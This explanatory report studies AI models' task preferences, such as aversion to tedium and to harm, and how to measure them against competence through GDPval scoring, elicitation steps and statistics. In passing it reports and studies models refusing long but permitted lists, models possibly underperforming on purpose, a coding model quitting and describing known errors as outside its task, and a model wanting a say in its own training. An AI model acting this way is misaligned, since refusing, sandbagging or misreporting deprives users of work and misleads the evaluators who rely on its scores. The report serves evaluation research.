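The models agreed with one another much more about questions than about office work. For a typical pair of models, the correlation was 0.79 for rankings of question categories and 0.53 for rankings of sectors. Some pairs did not agree at all about sectors. Part of the difference is probably noise, because position bias was larger on the office assignments and because, with only nine sectors, a few swaps in rank can change a correlation considerably.

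Strong models tended to agree with each other, as did weak ones, and noise doesn't easily explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups were trained differently or that some preferences appear only in more capable models. More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning that their estimated odds of choosing one option over another were further from even. So a firm that replaces its model with a more capable one should expect stronger preferences and perhaps a different ranking.

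How much the models agreed also depended on what they could do with their free time. They wrote similar essays, but their choices differed once they had a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has measured task preferences in several generations of its Claude models and reports them in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, subject, type and likely effect on the world, and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some options let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing", and Anthropic used their average rating as the zero point for the ratings.

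Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks. It ranked 87.2% of them below opting out, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive effect. It preferred open invitations such as "Do anything you like" to specific assignments, and slightly preferred easier tasks. It had no consistent preference for any subject or type of task.

A second experiment on Opus 4 supports the ranking without using pairs of tasks or Elo scores. Anthropic had another model play 850 different users and let Opus 4 end any conversation. Opus 4 left early most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help violating someone's privacy. It rarely left when they asked about coding or legal questions or wanted a concept explained.

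By April 2026, the test had grown to 3,600 tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Of these, 3,170 imitated what people ask Claude to do. The rest were unusual, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own topic. Anthropic ran 50 rounds like those of a Swiss chess tournament, pairing tasks with similar scores so far, because comparing every task with every other would have taken about 6.5 million choices. An LLM judge separately rated every task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, helpfulness, harmlessness and agency (how much freedom the task gives the model).

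The aversion to harm persisted. The 20 lowest-rated tasks were much the same for Mythos Preview and three other Claude models, and were largely requests to harass people or break into their accounts. But while Opus 4 had leaned towards easy tasks, Mythos Preview's ratings rose with difficulty, more steeply than those of any other model in the comparison. Anthropic changed the tasks between the two tests, which may partly explain the reversal. However, the models in the later comparison all ranked the same 3,600 tasks, and the correlation between their preferences and difficulty also seemed to increase with capability.

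Within this set, difficulty correlated with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83). Anthropic therefore interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, and reports that Mythos Preview tends to avoid simple, well-defined work. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that tedium aversion rises with capability, though the two studies used different tasks and methods. The result also weakens the explanation that models avoid tedious work mainly to avoid mistakes, since they would then avoid hard problems too.

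The results on freedom are harder to compare. Opus 4 liked invitations with no assignment, but in the later comparison only Mythos Preview's ratings clearly rose with agency. The earlier result is based on a handful of open invitations, and the later one on a judge's ratings of thousands of tasks, most of them everyday requests. A model could like being told it can do anything and still not care how much latitude it has in drafting a contract.

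Mythos Preview's preferences also diverged from its own view of what is useful. Anthropic varied how it asked the model to choose, for example by having it pick the more enjoyable task, or pick one from a queue whose leftovers would go to other agents. Most of the resulting rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89, but when the model was told to pick the most helpful task, the correlation with its ordinary ranking was only 0.48. In one case it preferred designing an art installation about an animal's senses to designing a cheap water filter, reasoning that the installation was captivating even though the filter was more useful. Both ideas had been among the sample of Opus 4's highest-rated tasks a year earlier.

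One of the alternative wordings asked Mythos Preview to choose a task without then doing it. The resulting ranking had a correlation of at least 0.73 with the standard one. So for this model and these tasks, the stated and revealed rankings were similar, although the instructions also differed in ways other than whether the model had to do the work.

Anthropic also compared the ratings with internal patterns that it associates with emotions, recorded just before the model began a task. In all four models, preferred tasks were associated with patterns of high arousal, such as surprise, and avoided tasks were often associated with patterns of indifference or resignation. Preference was only weakly and inconsistently correlated with how pleasant the associated emotion was (−0.14 to 0.22). Many of the preferred tasks involve people in serious trouble, such as an employee who has found evidence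 of fraud in a drug trial. Preference therefore seems more closely related to how engaging a task is than to how pleasant it is.

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the latest welfare assessment, which is where earlier system cards covered task preferences. This is mild evidence that the preferences have stayed similar, but it doesn't confirm any particular one.

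### Where the preferences might come from

Some of these preferences seem to come directly from post-training. Developers train models to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, and models choose questions they can answer helpfully and avoid risky ones. Wang and colleagues are unsurprised that models like coding tasks, since many models have been trained intensively on programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Software tasks also scored higher in more capable models, by every measure the researchers tried.

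This account does not explain tedium aversion well, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work, which many customers want. Training also doesn't seem to discourage work on real estate. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewards do not explain such preferences. But post-training mostly rewards a model for how well it does the task it is given, and rarely has it choose between two tasks. A model may get better at alphabetizing through thousands of rewarded attempts without becoming more or less likely to choose it. Its choices would then depend on side effects of training, such as which kinds of answer happened to earn the highest scores.

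One version of this idea is that models choose the tasks on which they expect to seem most helpful. Mythos Preview is evidence against this, because its ranking of tasks by helpfulness did not predict well which tasks it picked. More complicated versions remain possible, but nobody outside the companies can check them without knowing what the companies rewarded.

Models may also prefer some tasks because of the character that post-training gives the assistant. A curious and thoughtful character may include a taste for philosophy and complex problems, even if training never rewarded the choice of tasks. Gilg and colleagues provide the best evidence that character matters. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict how much the default assistant in a Gemma model favours a task. Under the assistant character, the probe scored harmful replies well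 below harmless ones on the same topics (a difference of −4.52). When a prompt gave the model an evil character, the probe scored the harmful replies higher (+1.15).

The original probe seems to detect how the current character evaluates a task, as well as what the task is about. To check whether it only detects the words of the prompt, Gilg and colleagues built a second probe from a model that only encodes text. The two probes gave similar results under the assistant character, but under the evil character only the second probe still scored harmful replies lower.

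Even a sentence in the prompt can change these evaluations. When the researchers told a model that it adored or hated cheese, its choices among cheese-related tasks shifted. The probe predicted the size of such shifts with a correlation of about 0.95. The steering that controlled the default assistant's choices also worked when the model played each of the six other characters they tested, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

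This suggests that different characters share part of the machinery for evaluating tasks but have different preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences underneath all the characters and found no sign of one. This counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that AIs have "private" preferences roughly as individual people do. But Gilg and colleagues did not test tedium, so it is not known whether a model playing a contented filing clerk would choose the list of 160 names. It would be easy to test this with Wang and colleagues' short and long lists and one extra sentence in the prompt.

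Models from ten providers could agree as much as they do because they trained on much of the same writing and absorbed the human attitudes in it. This explanation fits their aversion to tedium, since people have long complained about clerical work, but it fits their preferences among office sectors less well. If models had absorbed the relative prestige of occupations, finance should not rank among the least popular sectors, and health care should score above zero. Shared training text also doesn't explain why more capable models are more averse to tedium, unless they imitate human attitudes more faithfully. Wang and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so it isn't known how closely the models' ranking resembles a human one.

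Finally, an apparent preference for a category of task may be a preference for some other property that those tasks often share. Anthropic found that several recent Claude models liked inventing languages. When researchers changed the task in steps, Mythos Preview was just as keen to invent a system of music, mathematics or ecology, but much less keen when the language was reduced to a simple list of words. It preferred complexity and novelty, which inventing a language often involves.

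Ethical questions may be a similar case. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, all 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, avoided questions that called for an ethical judgement. Yet serious ethical dilemmas were among the tasks that Sonnet 4.6 liked best in Anthropic's ranking. Anthropic's dilemmas are detailed and typically involve a person who must decide soon, whereas a short question on Quora may need only a verdict. If that is the relevant difference, "ethics" is the wrong label for both results, and a firm that relied on it would misjudge which requests its model avoids.

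The same test could settle whether the subject matter explains models' preferences about real estate work. Researchers would keep an assignment's structure, length and attached files, but replace the flats with laboratory equipment.

If models still avoided the version about flats, the subject would matter. If they chose the two versions equally often, something else in the real estate assignments would explain why models avoid them.

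### Are the preferences "emergent"?

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. By this definition, a preference can stop being emergent when somebody thinks of a better explanation. The word can also mean either that developers did not intend a preference or that post-training did not produce it. The first claim is believable for tedium aversion, since a company that sells automation has no reason to want it. The second needs evidence about training that the study does not have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without base models they cannot test which preferences come from pre-training, or which post-training decisions caused the others.

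Developers are better placed to judge whether a preference was trained, because they know what they trained on. In interviews, Mythos Preview suggested changes to its own situation, such as having a say in how Anthropic trains it. Anthropic says it did not directly train the model to want these things, so it calls the preferences emergent. In hypothetical choices, the model chose such a change over saving a user a few hours of work 83% of the time, but over preventing a minor harm, such as an insult, only 12% of the time. The 83% fell to 59% when the question did not mention Anthropic's welfare team. These preferences are weaker than the trained aversion to harm, and they depend considerably on the wording.

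A preference that nobody trained directly can still be an indirect result of training. Mythos Preview often expresses uncertainty about whether it has experiences, sometimes without being asked. Anthropic investigated this with influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples contributed most to a given output. The examples it found were often about the model's character, especially uncertainty about its consciousness. An outside researcher who saw only the model's answers might well have thought the habit was emergent. Nobody has published a similar analysis of tedium aversion in Wang and colleagues' models.

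Researchers could compare at least some of the 20 models with their base models. Meta has published the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and DeepSeek has published the base model from which it made both DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. Since V3 and R1 share their pre-training, any reliable difference between their preferences would have to come from what happened after it. Testing a base model is harder, because researchers could not just tell it to choose. They would have to present the choice inside a document, perhaps a conversation with several completed examples. The model's answer would then depend on the sort of person the document seemed to be about, so a base model may have no single order of preference to compare with the assistant's.

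Prompts can change task preferences, as the cheese experiment shows, but showing that training does too would require measuring the same model's choices before and after a known piece of training. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to this by training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to unfamiliar scenarios. But the model only stated preferences about the world and had no work to do afterwards. The aversion to harmful tasks is the most likely example of a trained task preference, since developers aim for it and it appears in every Claude model that Anthropic compared. However, neither Wang and colleagues' experiments nor Anthropic's rankings of Opus 4 and Mythos Preview include the before-and-after measurement, and comparing successive models can't replace it because they differ in too many ways.

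Anthropic has the models such a study would need, since it saves copies of a model at various points in training and makes "helpful only" versions without the usual safeguards. If the early copies chose simple tasks as readily as hard ones and later copies did not, researchers could look for the cause in the training between them.

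## How is competence measured when a model may not be trying?

Competence scores are based on the work a model does, so a model that puts less effort into tasks it dislikes will score lower on them than it could. Its ranking of tasks by competence will then look more like its ranking by preference than it should, and the gap between preference and competence will seem smaller than it is. Measuring the gap therefore requires knowing both how good the work was and whether the model could have done better.

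### Four ways to score the same work

Suppose the letting office gives a model its spreadsheet of 160 tenants and asks for an alphabetical list with a short covering note to the landlord. A program can check the list against the correct order. Automatic checking takes little effort, gives the same result every time, and also works for more complicated jobs. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes 657 tasks in simulated versions of office software such as Gmail and Salesforce. When the model has finished, a program checks the software and counts the objectives achieved. The score is zero if the model has broken anything it should have left alone. But a simple program can't check whether the note to the landlord is tactful.

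In a blind comparison, a property manager sees the model's list and note beside a colleague's version, without labels, and picks the better one. The choice reflects tone, layout and relevance as well as accuracy, but the method is slow, and a colleague has to do the job by hand first.

The third source is expert opinion, in which the property manager reads the model's work by itself and decides whether it is fit to send. This judgment can differ from the result of a comparison. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), whose paper *GDPval* supplied the office tasks that Wang and colleagues used, asked other experts to rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (3% were catastrophic). The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of the ratings the new expert thought GPT-5's version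 was better. A firm that only needs an acceptable letter would learn more from these ratings than from the comparisons GPT-5 lost.

Finally, an LLM judge can take the property manager's place. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one and measured its agreement with human graders as the average of

1 − |H − A|,

where H is the human's verdict and A the judge's. A verdict is 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The judge agreed with a human grader 66% of the time, and two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures are closer than they look to what chance would produce, since two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Measured from that baseline, the judge lost about a quarter of the agreement between humans.

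The GPT-5 judge also agreed less with humans when assessing work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. Artificial Analysis reduces the problem in its own test of long office projects by sharing the judging among models from three companies.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations, five per sector except retail, which has four. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published 220 of these, five per occupation.

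A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished work. A poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows one in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write an illustrated guide to booking the club's lodgings from a list of steps and a set of screenshots. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. At least three people reviewed each task, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could do it with the information supplied. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists concierges under real estate, along with brokers, rental clerks and property managers, so that sector includes work much like the letting office's.

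To grade the 220 public tasks, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three professionals blindly compare each result with the human version. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour on average. The graders may still have guessed where some results came from, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

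A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred its work. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the public leaderboard also reports wins plus ties. If graders prefer the model 40% of the time, the professional 40% of the time and neither 20% of the time, the win rate is 40% but the score for wins plus ties is 60%. The model and the professional are equally good here, so a score just above 50% for wins plus ties doesn't show that a model has caught up. Neither number is the share of tasks that the model did correctly, because flawed work can win if the professional's is worse.

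GDPval scores have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 84.9% for that model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers the newest models. It uses the 220 public tasks but has LLM judges compare the models' work. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo score of 1866, but the next two models scored 1857 and 1856, too close for the order to mean much. Scores are relative to a DeepSeek model set at 1600, so they do not show how any of these models would do against a professional.

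None of these 2026 results is broken down by occupation. This is a serious limitation for measuring the gap, because an overall score of 84.9% doesn't show which kinds of work a model does best. The 2025 paper does break down its results by occupation. Every model it tested did badly in some occupations, but the strongest models came close to matching the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

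Five tasks are very few for judging how well a model does in an occupation. If a model's win rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over five tasks has a standard error of 30/√5, or about 13 points. The averages for two occupations would then have to differ by about 37 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averages for sectors, which have about 25 tasks each, are more reliable, with a standard error of 6 points.

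A model's score also depends on the file format a task requires. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the task called for plain text and 46% when it called for a PDF. Different occupations use different formats, so a model may score low on an occupation because of the type of file it has to produce.

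### Why a score is a floor

A model that does a task well has shown that it can, at least under those conditions. But a model may also do badly on a task it could do well, so its score is best read as a lower limit on its ability. Several features of a test can push the score well below what the model could achieve.

The way a test asks a question can lower a model's score. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared harder and easier ways of testing the same ability. To test grammar, for example, they asked models which of two sentences was more correct, and also measured which one the model assigned a higher probability. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar. In all four areas they tested, the more demanding method gave lower scores, and the difference was greatest for small models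 and those with little training. Poor instructions can lower larger models' scores too. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

The software around a model can affect its score even more. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard run already used the highest reasoning setting, so a lack of thinking time does not explain its lower score.

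Some tests also limit the length of the answer. Artificial Analysis generally allows 16,384 tokens for models that do not reason first, and anything beyond that is lost. A model may also refuse a task because it looks dangerous, and a score of zero then does not reflect its skill. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably to avoid such refusals, along with a guide to setting up its coding software.

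In one sense, effort is a setting that the customer chooses and pays for, which controls how much a model reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported in the conference version of their paper that a higher setting raised GDPval scores by up to 4.3 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1830 at its highest setting and 1753 at the next one down, which means that judges would prefer the work from the higher setting about 61% of the time. More computing does not always help, though. In OpenAI's figures, the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

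The second kind of effort is how thorough the model is at a given setting, which a task preference might affect. The conference version of *GDPval* also classifies the reasons graders gave for their choices. Factual errors turned up in 2.2% to 3.4% of the samples, depending on the model, and missing content in 3.8% to 8.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out an entire requested file in 7.8% of its samples. Such an omission could come from a software fault, a misread request or a model that stopped early, and the grader marks the work down by the same amount in each case.

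A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if it isn't inflated. The model may have been trained on the public tasks, passed the automated check without doing the task, or written in a style that LLM judges rate highly. Researchers have to rule these out before treating a good score as proof of ability.

### Elicitation, step by step

Elicitation raises the lower bound on a model's measured competence by removing obstacles one at a time. The researcher first makes sure the request includes the source files, the required format and the standard the work has to meet. The researcher then provides the tools a person would use for the job, a high reasoning setting and enough tokens to finish. After a trial run, the researcher reads the failures and adds instructions to prevent the common ones. The model can then make several attempts, and a person or another model picks the best. The last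 step is to train the model further on the task.

Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often lost because of its formatting, and that more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. They wrote a general prompt that told it to avoid unusual characters, turn each finished page into an image and check the images for mistakes. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its pages rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already inspect its pages before the new prompt but usually didn't, so the earlier score understated its competence.

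GPT-5 also picked the best of four attempts at each task. Repeated attempts can raise a score a great deal. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in four tries 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). But a firm benefits only if a person or program can recognize the good attempt. A program can check the list of tenants, but nobody may know which of four boiler diagnoses is right until the engineer has visited.

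Comparing a model's competence across tasks requires the same amount of elicitation for each task. If a researcher spends a week on prompts for writing notices and an afternoon on prompts for sorting names, the results will overstate how good the model is at writing notices relative to sorting. Researchers could easily make this mistake if they find sorting dull, as models apparently do.

### Telling unwilling from unable

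Here, a model is *unwilling* if it can do a task but tends not to when asked in the ordinary way. Suppose the letting office's model keeps returning the first forty names followed by "and so on". The following steps, ordered from least to most effort and intrusion, help to show whether it could have finished.

1. Repeat the request in fresh conversations, with slightly different wording. If the model produces the full list even occasionally, it is able to, barring luck. If it never does, little follows, because a settled unwillingness would look as regular as an inability. Twenty failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

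2. Ask for effort. The manager can add that the complete list matters and that a sample won't do. Appeals of this kind often improve written work, as Zhou and Ackerman found. A better result shows that the first attempt was not the model's best. It doesn't show that the model was holding back, since the added sentence may only have made clear that the office wanted all 160 names.

3. Split the task, for example into batches of ten. If the model handles every batch correctly, the length of the job was the obstacle. But splitting can remove difficulty as well as tedium. Sixteen sorted batches are not a sorted list, and merging them may be the part that the model can't do. The test is cleanest when each item is independent of the others.

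4. Change the credit offered, by telling the model that a partial list will earn partial marks. If it now starts work that it used to abandon, it was able to start. Whether it can finish remains open. A model that expects to fail at the full task has as much reason to respond to partial marks as one that avoids dull work.

5. Allow tools. A model that writes a short program to sort the names understands the task and can get it done, which is probably all the office cares about. It has not shown that it can sort 160 names without the program.

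6. Train the model on finished examples and test it on new names. If a few dozen lists are enough, the ability was probably there already, since so few examples could hardly teach alphabetical order from nothing. If it takes many thousands, the training may have created the skill. No sharp line separates the two, and in both cases the result describes a changed model, which may not be the one the office has.

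If all six steps fail, inability becomes the more likely explanation, but it isn't proved. Suppose a model that is merely unwilling would respond to a given step 80% of the time, while one that is unable would appear to respond 5% of the time by luck. A failed step then multiplies the odds of inability by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and two failed steps multiply them by about 23. This assumes the steps fail independently, which they often won't. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short might ignore both the repeated request and the plea for effort because of that training. A model could also underperform deliberately because a low score serves some purpose, in which case the first five steps may have no effect.

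Giving a model a formal way to quit helps graders distinguish giving up from trying and doing badly. In Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, a model can either submit its files or formally abandon the task and state a reason. The instructions allow it to abandon a task only when the task is impossible and add, "Do not use it to escape difficulty." A reluctant model might submit thin work to avoid breaking this rule, so the number of abandoned tasks is a minimum count of the times a model stopped trying.

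### A thousand French numbers

In the 2025 blog post *The refusal problem in large language models*, Goedecke asked GPT-4o for the number of letters in the French name of every number up to 1,000. GPT-4o said this was too much output or offered a few representative lines. Yet it gave ten or twenty lines without trouble, and if the user kept replying "continue", it worked through all thousand in blocks of twenty. It would also write a program to do the job.

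Splitting the task works well as a test here because the lines are independent. Telling the model to "continue" doesn't help it work out the next twenty numbers, so it must already have had whatever it needed to produce them. The main rival explanation is a limit on output. If a line takes about 15 tokens, the whole answer takes about 15,000, which is not far below the cap that Artificial Analysis sets for models of this type. Goedecke replies that models readily write the same amount of ordinary English prose. That is the right comparison, but the post doesn't give the length of the prose or the number of correct lines out of the thousand. The case is good evidence that GPT-4o was unwilling to write the list in one go, but weaker evidence that it could have done so without mistakes.

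Goedecke suggests several causes: training text contains few long mechanical lists, human raters may have marked such answers down during post-training, and a model that imitates people will imitate their reluctance to count to a thousand. Goedecke predicted that developers would solve the problem by about the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues found that newer, more capable models pick the shorter of two tedious lists, which suggests that the tendency partly persists, although picking a shorter list is not the same as refusing to write a long one.

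### A program with 258 errors

An informal experiment tried a change of credit on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small coding model that does not reason before it answers. The researchers asked it to add a file to a Python program and install a check that blocks any change while the code contains type errors, which are places where the code may handle the wrong kind of data. They then asked it to save its change and fix any errors that came up. The program started with 10, 51 or 258 type errors, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

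| Errors in the program | Runs that quit without saving | Of those, runs with no edits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 |

Among the runs that quit, nearly all had tried to repair something when there were ten errors, but almost none had when there were 258. The researchers then added a paragraph about grading to the 258-error version, though the model never received any marks. When the stated rule was full marks for a clean result and nothing otherwise, 1 run in 100 began a repair that the type checker could verify, compared with 41 in 100 when the rule was marks in proportion to the errors fixed.

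So the model could begin the repairs, which was not apparent from the runs in which it made no edits. It is unknown whether it could have finished them. No run fixed everything, but each was limited to 100 steps, and in 18 of the runs with partial credit the model was still making repairs when it reached the limit.

It is less clear why the offer worked. Dislike of a long, dull repair would explain the result, and so would an expectation of failure, since without partial credit an unfinished repair earned nothing. But the partial-credit paragraph also gave the model new information about the task. In one run without it, the model's closing message described the existing errors as outside the requirements. The paragraph defined the score as the share of errors fixed, which makes that reading very hard to sustain. A useful control would be to state that all 258 errors are part of the task,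 without mentioning marks. If that also produced about 40 repairs in 100, the original problem was a misunderstanding of the task.

The experiment also shows how an automatic check can mislead. One run with partial credit scored 0.996 because the type checker reported only one remaining error. That was a syntax error, and this type checker normally stops at a syntax error without looking for others. The true number of remaining errors was probably higher, and the model's closing message mentioned type errors throughout the code.

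### Long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could not write out the solutions to puzzles beyond a certain number of steps. Goedecke replied that they had mistaken a model that doesn't want to solve a problem for one that can't. The disagreement centres on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

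2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Each extra disc doubles the writing without requiring any new idea. A model could therefore know the method perfectly well and still stop because of the length.

The French numbers make this believable but can't establish it, because one wrong move in the puzzle spoils every move after it. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time, and the fifteen-disc puzzle practically never. Its score would fall toward zero as the puzzle grows, even though it knows the method and doesn't refuse to apply it.

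How an attempt ends helps separate these explanations. An answer that breaks off with a remark about the number of moves suggests unwillingness, or perhaps an expectation of failure. One that breaks off in the middle of a move has probably reached a token limit, and a full-length answer with an illegal move contains a mistake. A test that reports only the percentage of correct solutions counts all three the same way.

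Splitting the task would help here too, provided that the researcher supplies the position of the discs at the start of each part. A model that can continue correctly for twenty moves from any position has the skill that each step requires. The researcher could also easily let the model write a program that prints the solution, which would show that it knows the method. A sceptic could still doubt that the model can carry out a thousand dependent steps unaided. To settle that, the researcher would have to find a prompt that gets the model to try writing out the whole solution.

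## How can the gap be expressed as a number?

A researcher who has a preference score and a success rate for every task in a set can compare them with a correlation, which gives one number for the whole set, or a difference score, which gives one number for each task. Both are easy to calculate but can mislead when the set is small or the scores are noisy.

### Six office tasks

The figures in this table are invented. In this example, the letting office's model has chosen between these six tasks many times, and each task's Elo score is calculated from those choices. The model has then attempted each task 20 times with clear instructions and suitable tools.

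| Task (all figures invented) | Preference (Elo) | Success rate | Preference rank | Success rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the recycling rules | +200 | 90% | 1 | 2 | +0.41 |
| Diagnose a boiler fault by email | +150 | 40% | 2 | 6 | +2.45 |
| Answer a complaint | +50 | 80% | 3 | 3 | −0.14 |
| Summarize a lease | −50 | 70% | 4 | 4 | −0.34 |
| Alphabetize 160 names | −150 | 95% | 5 | 1 | −2.21 |
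| Recommend a plumber | −200 | 45% | 6 | 5 | −0.17 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences here are 1, 16, 0, 0, 16 and 1, which add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/210 = 0.03.

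The correlation is this close to zero because of two tasks, the boiler and the list of names. The other four tasks are in exactly the same order in both columns, and their correlation is 1. The overall correlation doesn't show which tasks are mismatched or in which direction. The manager would want to know both, since the model is likely to take on too many boilers and to avoid the names.

Six tasks are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The ordinary correlation, r, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.07. If the six tasks are a random sample of the office's work, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about −0.79 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or near zero. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side of r would take about 100 tasks.

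The last column of the table gives the difference score. Elo points and percentages are different units, so the researcher first standardizes each score by subtracting the average for the set and dividing by the standard deviation. The Elo scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 147, and the success rates have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 21. For the boiler,

gap = (150 − 0)/147 − (40 − 70)/21 = 1.02 + 1.43 = 2.45.

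A positive gap means the task ranks higher among the model's preferences than among its skills, and a negative gap means the opposite. The average squared gap always equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation, so both measure the same overall mismatch. The individual gaps also show which tasks contribute most to it. Here, the boiler and the names account for 97% of the sum of squared gaps.

However, the gap doesn't show whether the two scores are high or low. Answering a complaint and recommending a plumber have almost the same gap (−0.14 and −0.17), but the model's preference and success scores are both high for the complaint and both low for the plumber. The gaps are also relative to the other tasks in the set. If the model's success rate halved on every task, so that it diagnosed only 20% of boilers correctly, every gap and both correlations would stay the same.

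The order of the gaps can depend on the choice of scale. Elo scores measure the logarithm of the odds of being chosen, so a researcher could reasonably convert success rates to log odds too. This increases the distance between 90% and 95%. The gap for the names grows from −2.21 to −2.53 and the gap for the boiler shrinks from 2.45 to 2.29, so the names now have the largest gap in the table. Spearman's correlation stays the same because the conversion doesn't change the ranks.

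### Measurement error

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of the variation between tasks that is real and not noise. For success rates, we can estimate it from the number of runs. A rate p measured over 20 runs has an error variance of p(1 − p)/20, so the boiler success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The average error variance over the six tasks is 0.0083, and the variance of the six success rates is 0.0442, so about 19% of the variation is noise and the reliability is about 0.81.

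The usual way to estimate the reliability of a preference measurement is to measure twice and correlate the results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, from 0 to 100, and then rate them again. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. But ratings from before and after the model did the task correlated at only 0.64 to 0.71, depending on the questions. Doing the task may have changed the rating, so the drop may not all be noise. These are also stated preferences, and choices could be more or less reliable.

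Reliability also varied between models. Ratings from four of the five changed by about 5 points on average, while those from Llama 3.1 8B changed by 16. A noisier model will tend to show a weaker correlation between preference and competence, even if its real preferences match its skills just as well.

Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The standard correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of preference × reliability of competence).

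If both reliabilities are 0.8 and the observed correlation is 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on the results. In the example above, raising both reliabilities to 0.9 would increase the observed correlation only from 0.60 to about 0.68. Adding trials helps most when there are few to begin with. *Standard Formulation*, a guide to reliability, describes a test whose reliability rises from 0.60 to 0.75 when it grows from 6 items to 12, but only to 0.86 with 24 items.

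The correction assumes that the errors are random. If a model puts less effort into tasks it dislikes, the correlation is already too high, and dividing it by a number below 1 inflates it further. If the reliabilities are underestimated, the corrected figure can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

### Why a gap is noisier than its parts

A difference score contains the noise from both measures. For standardized scores the variance of the gap is 2 − 2r. Noise contributes 1 minus the reliability of preference, plus 1 minus the reliability of competence. Subtracting this noise from the variance and dividing by the variance gives

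reliability of the gap = (mean reliability − r) / (1 − r).

If the preference and competence measures each have a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is r = 0.6, the reliability of the gap is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Half the variation between gaps is then noise, compared with a fifth of the variation in each measure, because subtraction removes the real variation that preference and competence share but keeps the errors of both.

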